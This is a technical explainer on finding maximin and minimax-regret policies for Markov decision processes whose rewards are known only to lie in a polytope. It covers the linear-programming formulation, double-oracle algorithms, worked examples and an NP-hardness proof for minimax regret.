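# Computing maximin and minimax-regret policies in Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards

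## What are the two problems, and how do their answers differ?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices with partly random outcomes. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, and a reward for taking each action in each state. When someone can specify all of these, a computer can find the best plan efficiently. Often nobody can specify the rewards, because they represent what people want, and people find it hard to put exact numbers on that. The agent then has a set of candidate reward functions and needs a rule for picking a plan without knowing which one is true.

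The maximin rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over the candidate rewards. The minimax-regret rule selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best value the agent could have achieved had it known the reward. The two rules can recommend entirely different behaviour. If finitely many linear inequalities describe the candidate rewards, a single linear program gives a maximin policy, whereas computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

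### Policies as occupancy measures

S is the finite set of states and A is the finite set of actions. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, r(s,a) is the reward for that action, and α(s) is the probability that the process starts in s. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A randomized policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

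A second way to describe a policy makes the mathematics much easier. The occupancy measure f lists, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. Its entries obey a bookkeeping rule, one equation per state:

Σₐ f(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) f(s′,a′), with f ≥ 0,

where the sum on the right runs over every state s′ and action a′. The left side counts discounted visits to s. Each visit either happens at the start, which α(s) covers, or follows a visit somewhere else one step earlier, which is why γ multiplies the inflow. In the smallest possible case, one state whose only action leads back to itself, a discount factor of 0.9 gives f = 1 + 0.9f, so f = 10. In any MDP the entries of f add up to 1/(1−γ).

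Every policy yields an f that satisfies these flow constraints, and every such f comes from some policy. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives the formula for recovering the policy from f, in which π(a|s) is f(s,a) divided by the total of f over all actions in s. (In a state that the policy never reaches, any choice will do.) Picking a policy is therefore the same as picking a point in the set F of valid occupancy measures.

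Written in terms of f, the value of a policy is the dot product r·f, which is the sum of each reward times the discounted number of times the agent collects it. This value is linear in f when the reward is fixed and linear in r when the policy is fixed. It is not linear in the probabilities π(a|s), because an early choice changes how often the agent reaches later states.

### Where the set of rewards comes from

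A reward-uncertain MDP, called an imprecise-reward MDP in some papers, replaces the single reward vector r with a set R of feasible reward vectors, while everything else remains known. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, dating from 2009) gives three reasons why only such a set may be available. People find it very hard to turn preferences into precise numbers, and an MDP needs a number for every state and action. People also easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states.

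One test case allocates three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. Even this toy version has 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. In the real application, a server must run intensive optimization and simulation to calculate the value of a single allocation to that server.

Partial knowledge of the rewards usually takes the form of linear inequalities. An expert may give upper and lower bounds on a reward. A user may answer a question such as "is r(s,a) at least 5?", and either answer rules out some reward functions. Observed behaviour also gives inequalities, assuming the person observed acts optimally. If their occupancy measure is h, then r·h ≥ r·g for the occupancy measure g of every other policy, and each of these conditions is linear in r. Together, the inequalities define the reward polytope, the set of all r with Cr ≤ d, where each row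 of the matrix C and the matching entry of d hold one inequality. The polytope must also be bounded. When the only information is a separate lower and upper bound on each entry of r, the polytope is a box, and this special case is usually called interval rewards.

Everything that follows assumes that the true reward lies in R. If the expert's bounds are wrong, or the person observed was making mistakes, neither rule guarantees anything.

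### The two rules in symbols

The worst-case value of a policy f is the minimum of r·f over all r in R. A maximin policy makes that minimum as high as possible:

maximin value = max_f min_r r·f.

Regret needs a benchmark. Let V*(r) be the optimal value, the highest value that any policy reaches if r is the true reward. Each policy's value is a linear function of r, and V*(r) is the upper envelope of these functions, so, as Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, point out, it is convex and piecewise linear. The definitions then build on each other:

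- The regret of f under r is V*(r) − r·f.
- The max regret of f is the largest regret over all r in R. A reward at which it occurs is a witness reward.
- The minimax regret of R is the smallest max regret that any policy achieves, min_f max_r [V*(r) − r·f]. A policy that achieves it is a minimax-regret policy.

Both rules come with a guarantee. A maximin policy with value v earns at least v whatever the true reward. With a minimax-regret policy whose max regret is δ, no other policy would have done better by more than δ, again whatever the true reward. (Machine learning also uses "regret" for the losses an agent accumulates while it learns. Here nothing is learned, and the word has only the meaning above.)

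The statistician Abraham Wald made the worst case a general criterion for making decisions in the 1940s. Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret as an alternative, though Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse it.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to use minimax regret even though it is the more complicated rule. The paper considers a setting where the transition probabilities are uncertain and the rewards are known. A low worst-case value may mean that the policy is bad or that the circumstances are bad for every policy. Worst-case value cannot distinguish these cases, but regret can, because it compares each policy only with what was achievable in the same circumstances.

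### A three-action example

In an example with a single decision and three actions, action 0 has a known reward of 1. The reward of action 1 lies between 0 and 10, and that of action 2 between 0 and 8. With one state and γ = 0, the flow constraints require only that the three entries of f be nonnegative and sum to 1, so f is the list of action probabilities (p₀, p₁, p₂).

The maximin policy is easy to find. Whatever the probabilities, the worst case is that actions 1 and 2 are both worth 0, and the policy then earns p₀. This is highest when p₀ = 1, so the maximin policy always takes action 0 and is guaranteed to earn 1.

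To find a policy's maximum regret, it is enough to check the four corners of the box. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of r minus a linear one, so it is convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The table gives each policy's regret at each corner, with r listing the rewards of actions 0, 1 and 2 in that order.

| Policy | r = (1,0,0) | r = (1,10,0) | r = (1,0,8) | r = (1,10,8) | Max regret | Guaranteed value |
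|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 (maximin) | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 5/9, action 2 with 4/9 (minimax regret) | 1 | 40/9 | 40/9 | 8/9 | 40/9 | 0 |
| *Optimal value V\*(r)* | *1* | *10* | *8* | *10* | | |

The mixture in the fourth row has a max regret of exactly 40/9, about 4.4, and an averaging argument shows that no policy can do better. The regret of a policy is 10 − p₀ − 10p₁ at (1,10,0) and 8 − p₀ − 8p₂ at (1,0,8). Since p₁ + p₂ = 1 − p₀, the average of these two regrets with weights 4/9 and 5/9 is 40/9 + (31/9)p₀. The larger of the two is never below this average, so every policy has a max regret of at least 40/9, and any probability on action 0 raises this bound.

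The maximin policy puts all its probability on action 0, while the minimax-regret policy puts none there. The maximin choice depends only on the case where both risky actions are worth 0, and in that case even a fully informed agent could earn only 1. Giving up action 0 there loses 1 unit, whereas keeping it when action 1 is worth 10 loses 9. Minimax regret compares these two losses on one scale, but its policy guarantees no positive reward. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a reward of 0 really is and whether the reward numbers already reflect it.

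When the reward is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but when it is unknown, randomizing can do better. In the table, the best deterministic choice for minimizing max regret is action 1, whose max regret of 8 is nearly twice that of the mixture. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) search only deterministic policies, mainly for computational reasons, and acknowledge that randomized ones may do better on some problems.

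Removing action 2 doesn't change the maximin policy, but the minimax-regret policy becomes action 0 with probability 1/10 and action 1 with probability 9/10, for a max regret of 0.9. Removing an action the agent might have used therefore makes it use one it had dropped. This can happen because a policy's regret depends on every alternative, through V*(r), while its worst-case value depends only on the policy itself. The V*(r) term also makes minimax regret hard to compute.

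Maximin is usually criticized as too conservative. Regan and Boutilier tested this criticism on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, in which a simulated user answered questions about reward bounds. Minimax-regret policies had a much smaller actual shortfall under the true reward than maximin policies. This measure favors minimax regret, and the true rewards were drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary. More surprisingly, the best regret-based procedure also led on guaranteed value, except in the early stages, because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

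### What "hard to compute" means

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. For example, the best policy for one known reward can be found by maximizing r·f subject to the flow constraints. For the two-server problem, this linear program has 900 variables and 90 equations. Checking the deterministic policies one at a time would require evaluating 10⁹⁰ of them.

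An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and later interior-point methods did so quickly in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. An optimization problem can be turned into such a question by adding a threshold, for example by asking whether any policy is worth at least 5.

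NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though the proof may be hard to find. In the example, the answer to "Does action 0 ever have regret above 8?" is yes. The proof consists of the reward (1,10,0) and the rival action 1, which give a regret of 10 − 1 = 9. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short, checkable proof. "Is the max regret of action 0 at most 8?" belongs there, because the same reward and rival action prove that the answer is no. A "yes" to that question is harder to certify, since it makes a claim about every reward in R.

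Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of one problem into another that preserve the answers. A fast method for the second problem therefore gives a fast method for the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a problem as NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would put all of NP inside P.

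Nobody knows whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics and expects that the two differ, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity. He adds that even if they do, practical solvers could still handle the instances people care about. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs as problems grow, so small cases like the one above may take only a few lines of arithmetic.

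"NP-hard" also does not mean "needs exponential time". That reading was always imprecise, and it is now riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into satisfiability adds too many variables. The refutation has no practical effect so far, since the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

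## Why can a maximin policy be found by linear programming?

Linear programming duality turns the maximin problem, max_f min_r r·f, into a linear program. As written, the problem is not linear, because it nests a minimization inside a maximization and its objective multiplies two unknowns, the policy f and the reward r. The argument is easiest to follow with an imaginary adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst reward for it in R.

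### From two optimizations to one

Once the agent has fixed a policy f, only r is unknown, so the adversary faces an ordinary linear program, minimizing r·f over all r with Cr ≤ d.

The inequalities that define R can also prove that r·f never falls below a certain level. Give each inequality a weight yᵢ ≥ 0, multiply the inequality by its weight, and add up the results. Every r in R then satisfies (Cᵀy)·r ≤ d·y. If the weights also satisfy Cᵀy = −f, this becomes

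r·f ≥ −d·y for every r in R.

Any such set of weights is a proof that the policy earns at least −d·y. Finding the best proof is another linear program, called the dual of the adversary's problem:

maximize −d·y subject to Cᵀy = −f, y ≥ 0.

The strong duality theorem says that the best provable bound equals the true minimum whenever that minimum exists, and here it does because R is bounded and not empty. The agent's problem is now a maximization inside a maximization, which is the same as one maximization over f and y together:

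maximize −d·y

subject to Σₐ f(s,a) − γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) f(s′,a′) = α(s) for every state s,

Cᵀy = −f, f ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

No unknown multiplies another, so this is a linear program. Its solution contains a maximin policy f and a proof y of what that policy guarantees. *Linear Programming with interval right handsides* (Gabrel, Murat and Remli, 2007) describes the same step for linear programs whose objective coefficients lie in intervals, and credits it to Averbakh and Lebedev.

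If the user in the three-action example adds that actions 1 and 2 are together worth at least 4, the linear program gives a different maximin policy. Instead of always taking action 0, which guarantees 1, the policy takes actions 1 and 2 with probability ½ each, which guarantees 2. The proof of this guarantee multiplies the new inequality r₁ + r₂ ≥ 4 by ½ and gives the other inequalities zero weight, so ½r₁ + ½r₂ ≥ 2.

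With m inequalities, the program has |S||A| + m variables and |S||A| + |S| equations. For the two-server problem, with an upper and a lower bound on each of the 900 rewards, it has 2,700 variables and 990 equations. These numbers grow linearly with the number of state-action pairs and inequalities, so any polynomial-time method for linear programming, of which Khachiyan's was the first, computes a maximin policy in polynomial time.

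That guarantee became stronger on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, which Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Khachiyan's method may need more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits, but a strongly polynomial algorithm does not. Discounted MDPs already had such an algorithm, as Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, but the maximin program adds an arbitrary matrix C to the MDP's own constraints.

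### The worst reward is the one with the lowest optimal value

John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a second view of the problem. It applies when two players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and the payoff is linear in each player's choice, and it says that the order in which they choose does not affect the result. F and R meet these conditions, so

max_f min_r r·f = min_r max_f r·f = min_r V*(r).

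No policy can guarantee more than V*(r) for any r in R, because V*(r) is the most that any policy can earn under r. The theorem shows that some policy guarantees the lowest of these values. In the example with the extra inequality, R contains the reward (1,2,2), under which even a fully informed agent earns only 2, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.

Computing the maximin value therefore means minimizing V*, which is convex. A convex function has no false valleys: once no small step lowers it, no large step will either. (Minimax regret requires maximizing a convex function over R, which is where its difficulty begins.) The dual of the maximin program carries out this minimization directly:

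minimize α·v

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

Cr ≤ d.

This is the textbook linear program for the optimal values v of an ordinary MDP, except that r is a variable and the last line has been added.

Finding the worst reward may not be enough to identify a maximin policy, because many policies can be optimal for that reward and only some of them are maximin policies. At (1,2,2), for example, always taking action 1 is optimal and earns 2, but it earns nothing if the adversary then moves to (1,0,4). The vector f in the maximin program is always a maximin policy.

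### Interval rewards need no new program at all

When R is a box, any MDP solver can find a maximin policy. The entries of f are never negative, so lowering a reward can never raise a policy's value. The adversary's best response to any policy is therefore to set every reward to its lower bound. A maximin policy is then an optimal policy for the vector of lower bounds, and at least one such policy is deterministic. Gabrel and colleagues note the same shortcut for any linear program with interval objective coefficients and nonnegative variables.

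This makes the rule easy to compute, but it also means that the upper bounds have no effect. If a user answers a question by lowering the upper bound on some reward, the maximin policy doesn't change. The rule also assumes that every reward is as bad as possible at once, even if the user would consider that combination absurd. Inequalities that link several rewards, such as r₁ + r₂ ≥ 4, can rule out such combinations, and the full program is needed to handle them.

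### The hidden-sensor game

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a case where the adversary is real. A robot must cross a building to reach a goal while spending little time in view of sensors that an opponent has placed there. The robot has a map of the building but cannot detect the sensors.

Each possible sensor placement gives a cost vector, with extra cost for every cell a sensor can see. Costs are negative rewards, so the robot minimizes its highest expected cost instead of maximizing its lowest expected reward. The game has no discounting, but the robot can always reach a goal where costs stop. The mathematics is otherwise the same.

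The opponent chooses from a finite list of cost vectors c₁, …, c_k, which makes the duality step unnecessary. A single extra variable z stands for the highest cost:

minimize z subject to the flow constraints and cᵢ·f ≤ z for every i.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its extremes at the corners, so a finite list of the corner vectors can describe the same problem as a list of inequalities. The two lists can differ enormously in length. If each of 900 rewards lies in its own interval, the box of possible rewards takes 1,800 inequalities to describe but has 2⁹⁰⁰ corners.

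One of the test maps was a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles for a game of robot laser tag. The opponent could put one sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. In the solution, the robot randomizes over several routes to three goals, and the opponent randomizes too, with 99% of the probability on four of the 32 placements.

The linear program grows with the map, and general solvers don't take advantage of its being almost an ordinary planning problem. When the cost vector is fixed, a specialized planner such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the best route very quickly. McMahan and colleagues call such a planner an oracle and build two algorithms around it.

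The single-oracle algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, the planner finds the best policy against the opponent's current mixture of cost vectors and adds it to the list. A small linear program then finds the opponent's best mixture against the listed policies. When the planner returns a policy that is already on the list, the algorithm has found the solution. This works well if the opponent has few options, but with two sensors and 100 possible locations there are already 4,950 placements, and storing all their cost vectors becomes a problem.

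**Double oracle.** The double-oracle algorithm therefore keeps a short list for each side. It starts with one policy and one cost vector and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only what is on their lists. This gives a mixture of policies and a mixture of cost vectors.
2. Find the robot's best policy against the opponent's mixture and add it to the robot's list. The cost of this policy is a lower bound on the value of the full game.
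3. Find the cost vector that is worst for the robot's mixture and add it to the opponent's list. The resulting cost is an upper bound.
4. Stop when the two bounds are close enough.

If neither side finds a new option, the bounds are equal and the mixtures solve the full game. This must happen eventually because both sides have finitely many options. Stopping earlier leaves an error no larger than the gap between the bounds.

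The table gives the solution times on the map of the hall, divided into coarser or finer grids. The robot could move in 16 directions from each cell.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program | Double oracle | Rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 | 30× |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 | 12× |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 | 270× |
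| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 | 124× |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 | 476× |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not attempted | 39.8 s | 17 | – |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 | – |

The largest speed-ups should be discounted somewhat, because the direct solver was running short of memory on the three problems in the middle of the table. McMahan and colleagues ran everything on a 1 GHz Pentium III with 512 MB of memory. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, with speed-ups of 12 to 30 times. The oracle times also leave out the overhead of calling the linear-programming software. Still, the algorithm needed only 15 to 17 rounds on the largest grid, which has nearly a million state-action pairs. The double-oracle version beat the single-oracle version on all seven problems, by the widest margin where the opponent had many placements to choose from.

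The double-oracle algorithm may not be this fast on other problems. An MDP has exponentially many deterministic policies, and in a bad case the lists could grow until the algorithm is slower than the direct linear program. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this kind of growth occurs in two richer classes of games, partially observable stochastic games and extensive-form games. The double-oracle algorithm can be faster in practice, but the polynomial-time guarantee for maximin policies comes from the linear program.

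Regan and Boutilier used a variation of the algorithm to compute maximin policies and found it significantly faster than computing minimax regret. Their reward sets were boxes, so solving one ordinary MDP with every reward at its lower bound would have given the same maximin value.

### Why the agent must not see its rewards

The linear program assumes that the agent learns nothing about the true reward while it acts. If the robot could tell when a sensor detected it, it could peek into a corridor and turn back if detected. This plan depends on what the robot observes, so no single occupancy measure f can describe it for all cost vectors. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the true cost vector is a hidden part of the state and each cost incurred gives information about it. Such problems are generally much harder to solve.

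The agent may remember its past states and actions, but this doesn't help. They carry no information about the reward, and every policy that uses them has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy.

McMahan and colleagues describe two situations that fit the assumption: observation is impossible, or it comes too late to be useful, as when the robot loses the game as soon as a sensor detects it. If the assumption fails, the maximin policy's guarantee still holds, but a policy that reacts to observations might guarantee more.

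The assumption also holds when nothing is hidden and a policy is judged by its worst case. In another of their examples, a welding robot is scored by three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision respectively, and any of them can eliminate it. Each judge's preferences give one cost vector, and the program finds the policy whose worst score is as good as possible.

### Why the best policy may be random

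For a known reward, r·f is linear in f, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of F, and the corners of F are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The worst-case value, min_r r·f, is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave and its maximum can lie in the interior of F, where policies are randomized.

If the robot always takes the same corridor, the opponent will place the sensor there. The opponent may know the probability of each route, but must place the sensor before the robot draws one. In the example with r₁ + r₂ ≥ 4, the best deterministic policy is action 0, which guarantees 1, while the mixture guarantees 2.

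This guarantee applies to the average reward. If the true reward is (1,4,0), the mixture earns 4 half the time and nothing otherwise. A designer who needs a guaranteed minimum reward on every run does not get one from a randomized maximin policy.

### Deterministic policies make maximin hard

Practical concerns can justify ruling out randomized policies. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, mention hospitals, where choosing treatments at random raises liability questions, and self-driving cars, whose behaviour pedestrians need to predict. Deterministic policies are also easier to verify and explain.

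Their paper builds on a model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* to make maximin less pessimistic. Every reward has a nominal value and may deviate from it, but a budget limits how many states can deviate at once. For example, if each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 1%, Mannor, Mebel and Xu's formula implies that there is at least a 95% probability that at most four deviate, so planning for all 100 to deviate would be excessive.

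When only the rewards are uncertain, randomized maximin policies remain easy to compute in this model. For a fixed policy, each state's possible loss can be worked out separately, and the adversary simply takes the largest ones. Mannor and colleagues prove that the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time, and that it reduces to a linear program if the set of possible rewards at each state is a polytope. (With uncertain transitions, this version of the model becomes NP-hard.)

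Wu and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two periods and a budget of one, which allows only one terminal reward to deviate. Their proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether 3n whole numbers that add up to nB can be divided into n groups that each add up to B.

In the MDP version of the puzzle, the process first moves to one of 3n states, reaching state i with probability bᵢ/(nB), where bᵢ is the i-th number. There the agent picks one of n final states. Each final state gives a reward of 1, but the adversary may reduce one of these rewards to 0, and it chooses the final state that the agent is most likely to reach. The worst-case value is therefore 1 minus the largest probability of reaching any one final state. It can equal 1 − 1/n only if all n probabilities are equal, and a deterministic policy can make them equal only by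 solving the puzzle. A randomized policy can make them equal without solving the puzzle, by picking a final state uniformly at random.

The same construction works for the reward polytope used above. If each of the n rewards lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at least n − 1, the corners of the polytope are exactly the adversary's options. Describing the polytope takes only 2n + 1 inequalities.

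Limiting the search to deterministic policies, as Lutz and colleagues do, makes the maximin problem with uncertain rewards harder. The linear program is not a reliable substitute for that search, because a randomized policy can guarantee more than any deterministic one. For example, suppose two actions lead to two different final states, each with a reward of 1, and the adversary can cancel one of the rewards. Choosing between the actions by coin flip guarantees an expected reward of ½, while every deterministic policy guarantees 0.

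With more periods and a larger budget, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best deterministic worst-case value unless P equals NP. For two periods and one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of that value. In their tests on 93 instances, the lowest result they report is 91% of the optimum. All of these instances had two periods and a budget of one, so the tests provide little evidence about longer problems.

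## Why is a minimax-regret policy hard to compute?

The maximin program works because finding the worst reward for a fixed policy f is itself a linear program. Regret compares f with the policy that would have been best, so the adversary now chooses two things, a reward r and a rival policy g:

max regret of f = max_r [V*(r) − r·f] = max over r and g of r·(g − f).

Even when f is fixed, the adversary's problem contains r·g, a product of two unknowns, so it is no longer a linear program. The duality step that produced the maximin program therefore doesn't apply.

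### False peaks

Each half of the adversary's problem is easy on its own. For a fixed rival policy, finding the worst reward is a linear program, and for a fixed reward, finding the best rival is ordinary planning. But alternating between the two until nothing changes can stop at a rival and reward that don't maximize regret.

In the three-action example, one policy chooses actions 1 and 2 with probability ½ each. If the method starts with action 2 as the rival, the reward that most favours this rival is (1,0,8), where the policy earns 4 and has regret 4. Action 2 is also the best rival at (1,0,8), so the method stops. But the policy's max regret is 5, reached at (1,10,0) against action 1.

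The regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of r, so checking the corners of R was enough in that example. But a convex function can have many local maxima on R. Every small move away from (1,0,8) lowers the regret of the half-and-half policy, so a local search at that corner can't detect that a distant corner has higher regret.

A box with n uncertain rewards has 2ⁿ corners, but that number alone does not make the problem hard. When the adversary minimizes a linear function, any local minimum is also a global minimum, so an algorithm can ignore almost all of the corners. Maximizing a convex function is harder because a local maximum may not be global, and there is no general way to rule out corners without examining them unless P equals NP.

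The agent's side of the problem remains easy because it only requires minimizing a convex function. For each r, regret is linear in f, so max regret is convex in f because it is the maximum of linear functions. If the corners of R were few enough to list, the agent could minimize its max regret with a linear program that has one inequality per corner.

### The value of knowing the reward

Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a second description of minimax regret, as it did for the maximin value. The theorem doesn't apply directly because regret is not linear in r. But if the adversary chooses a probability distribution μ over the corners of R instead of a single reward, the expected regret is linear in μ. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, by Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, sets up minimax regret as this kind of game, with both players choosing at random.

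Allowing the adversary to randomize does not change the max regret of a policy, since an average of regrets never exceeds the largest of them. The expected regret of f under μ is E[V*(r)] − E[r]·f, which is linear in f and in the probabilities that make up μ. The order of the two choices therefore doesn't matter:

min_f max_μ (E[V*(r)] − E[r]·f) = max_μ min_f (E[V*(r)] − E[r]·f).

On the right, the agent knows μ and picks the f with the highest E[r]·f. By definition, the value of that policy is V*(E[r]), so

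minimax regret = max_μ ( E[V*(r)] − V*(E[r]) ).

The formula also holds if μ ranges over all distributions on R. Because V* is convex, moving probability from an interior point to the corners of R without changing the mean never lowers E[V*(r)].

E[V*(r)] is the most an agent can earn on average if it learns the reward before acting, and V*(E[r]) is the most it can earn on average if it knows only the reward's distribution. The difference is the expected value of perfect information about the reward. Minimax regret is therefore the maximum of this value over all the beliefs that R permits.

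In the three-action example, the adversary puts weight 4/9 on (1,10,0) and 5/9 on (1,0,8). An informed agent earns 10 or 8, for an average of 40/9 + 40/9 = 80/9. The mean reward is (1, 40/9, 40/9), so an uninformed agent can earn at most 40/9 on average. The difference is 40/9, the minimax regret found earlier.

The formula also gives the right answer for a two-action example in Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009). The first action's reward lies between 0 and 3, and the second's lies between 1 and 2. If the rewards are equally likely to be (0,2) or (3,1), an agent that knows them earns 2.5 on average. An agent that doesn't know them earns 1.5 on average with either action, so knowing the rewards is worth 1. This equals the max regret of Xu's minimax-regret policy, which chooses each action half the time.

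In both examples, the adversary's mean reward makes the agent indifferent between the two actions it uses. This is typical, because information is worth most when it can change the decision. The maximin adversary instead looks for the single reward with the lowest V*(r), and information is worth nothing at any single reward.

The first term of the new objective is linear in μ and the second is the negative of a convex function, so the objective is concave and every local maximum is global. But μ has one probability for every corner of R, and there may be exponentially many corners.

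### Hiding a logic puzzle in the rewards

None of this proves that the problem is hard, since some method might avoid the false peaks. A proof needs a reduction from a problem known to be hard, and not-all-equal 3-SAT is a convenient one. Its formulas consist of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause has at least one true literal and one false one. Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

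For a formula with n variables, build an MDP with n states, all equally likely as the start. State i has two actions, which pay xᵢ and −xᵢ, and then the process ends. The numbers xᵢ are unknown, and the reward polytope R restricts them in two ways:

- Each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1.
- For each clause, the sum of its three variables lies between −1 and 1, with a minus sign on any variable that the clause negates. For the clause (x₁, x₂, not x₃), the condition is −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≤ 1.

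Let 1 stand for true and −1 for false. Three literals with the same truth value add up to 3 or −3, and any other three add up to 1 or −1. An assignment of 1s and −1s therefore lies in R exactly when it satisfies the formula.

An agent that knows the rewards takes the better action in each state and earns |xᵢ| there, so V*(x) is the average of the |xᵢ|. Let M be the largest value of this average over R. The minimax regret of the MDP is M, which can be proved in two steps.

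1. *No policy has a max regret below M.* If x is in R, then so is −x, because every condition is symmetric. Changing the sign of x changes the sign of any policy's value v but leaves V* the same, so the policy's regret is V*(x) − v at one of the two rewards and V*(x) + v at the other. The larger of these is at least V*(x). Choosing the x with the highest V*(x) gives a regret of at least M.
2. *Flipping a coin in every state achieves M.* The coin-flip policy earns 0 whatever the reward, so its regret at x is exactly V*(x), which is never more than M.

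Since no |xᵢ| exceeds 1, M can equal 1 only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1, and such a point lies in R only if it satisfies the formula. The minimax regret is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and less than 1 otherwise. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing minimax regret would thus make it possible to solve not-all-equal 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Even estimating the minimax regret with an error below 1/(3n) is NP-hard, because such an estimate would distinguish the two cases. Suppose every |xᵢ| were above 1/3, and round each xᵢ to 1 or −1 according to its sign. If the three literals of some clause then had the same value, their unrounded sum would have been above 1 or below −1, which is impossible in R. The rounded point would therefore satisfy the formula. So if the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one |xᵢ| is 1/3 or less, and M is at most 1 − 2/(3n).

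The maximin value of the same MDP is 0. The coin-flip policy guarantees 0, and no policy can guarantee more, because R contains the point where every xᵢ is 0.

### Finding the policy is hard too

In this MDP, only the number M is hard to find. The minimax-regret policy flips a coin in every state, regardless of the formula. An agent needs a policy but may not need to know its exact regret, so to show that the policy is also hard to compute, the argument needs an MDP whose minimax-regret policy depends on the answer to the puzzle.

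One extra decision is enough. At the start, the agent either enters the MDP above and collects a bonus of 1, or takes an outside option that pays y, where y is unknown and lies between 0 and 3. (Dividing the later rewards by γ cancels the discount for the extra step.) Let p be the probability that the agent enters, and suppose for now that it flips coins once inside. For a fixed policy, regret is convex in y, so only two cases matter:

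- If y = 0, entering was right. An informed agent earns up to 1 + M, while this one earns p, so its regret is up to 1 + M − p.
- If y = 3, the outside option was right, since entering pays at most 2. The agent earns p + 3(1 − p), so its regret is 2p.

Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = (M + 1)/3, which gives a minimax regret of 2(M + 1)/3. Replacing the coin flips inside with other choices cannot lower the maximum regret because, by the same symmetry as before, for each x the regret at either x or −x is at least as high as with coin flips. Every minimax-regret policy therefore enters with probability (M + 1)/3. This probability is 2/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 2/3 − 2/(9n) if it is not, so we can solve the puzzle by reading it off the policy.

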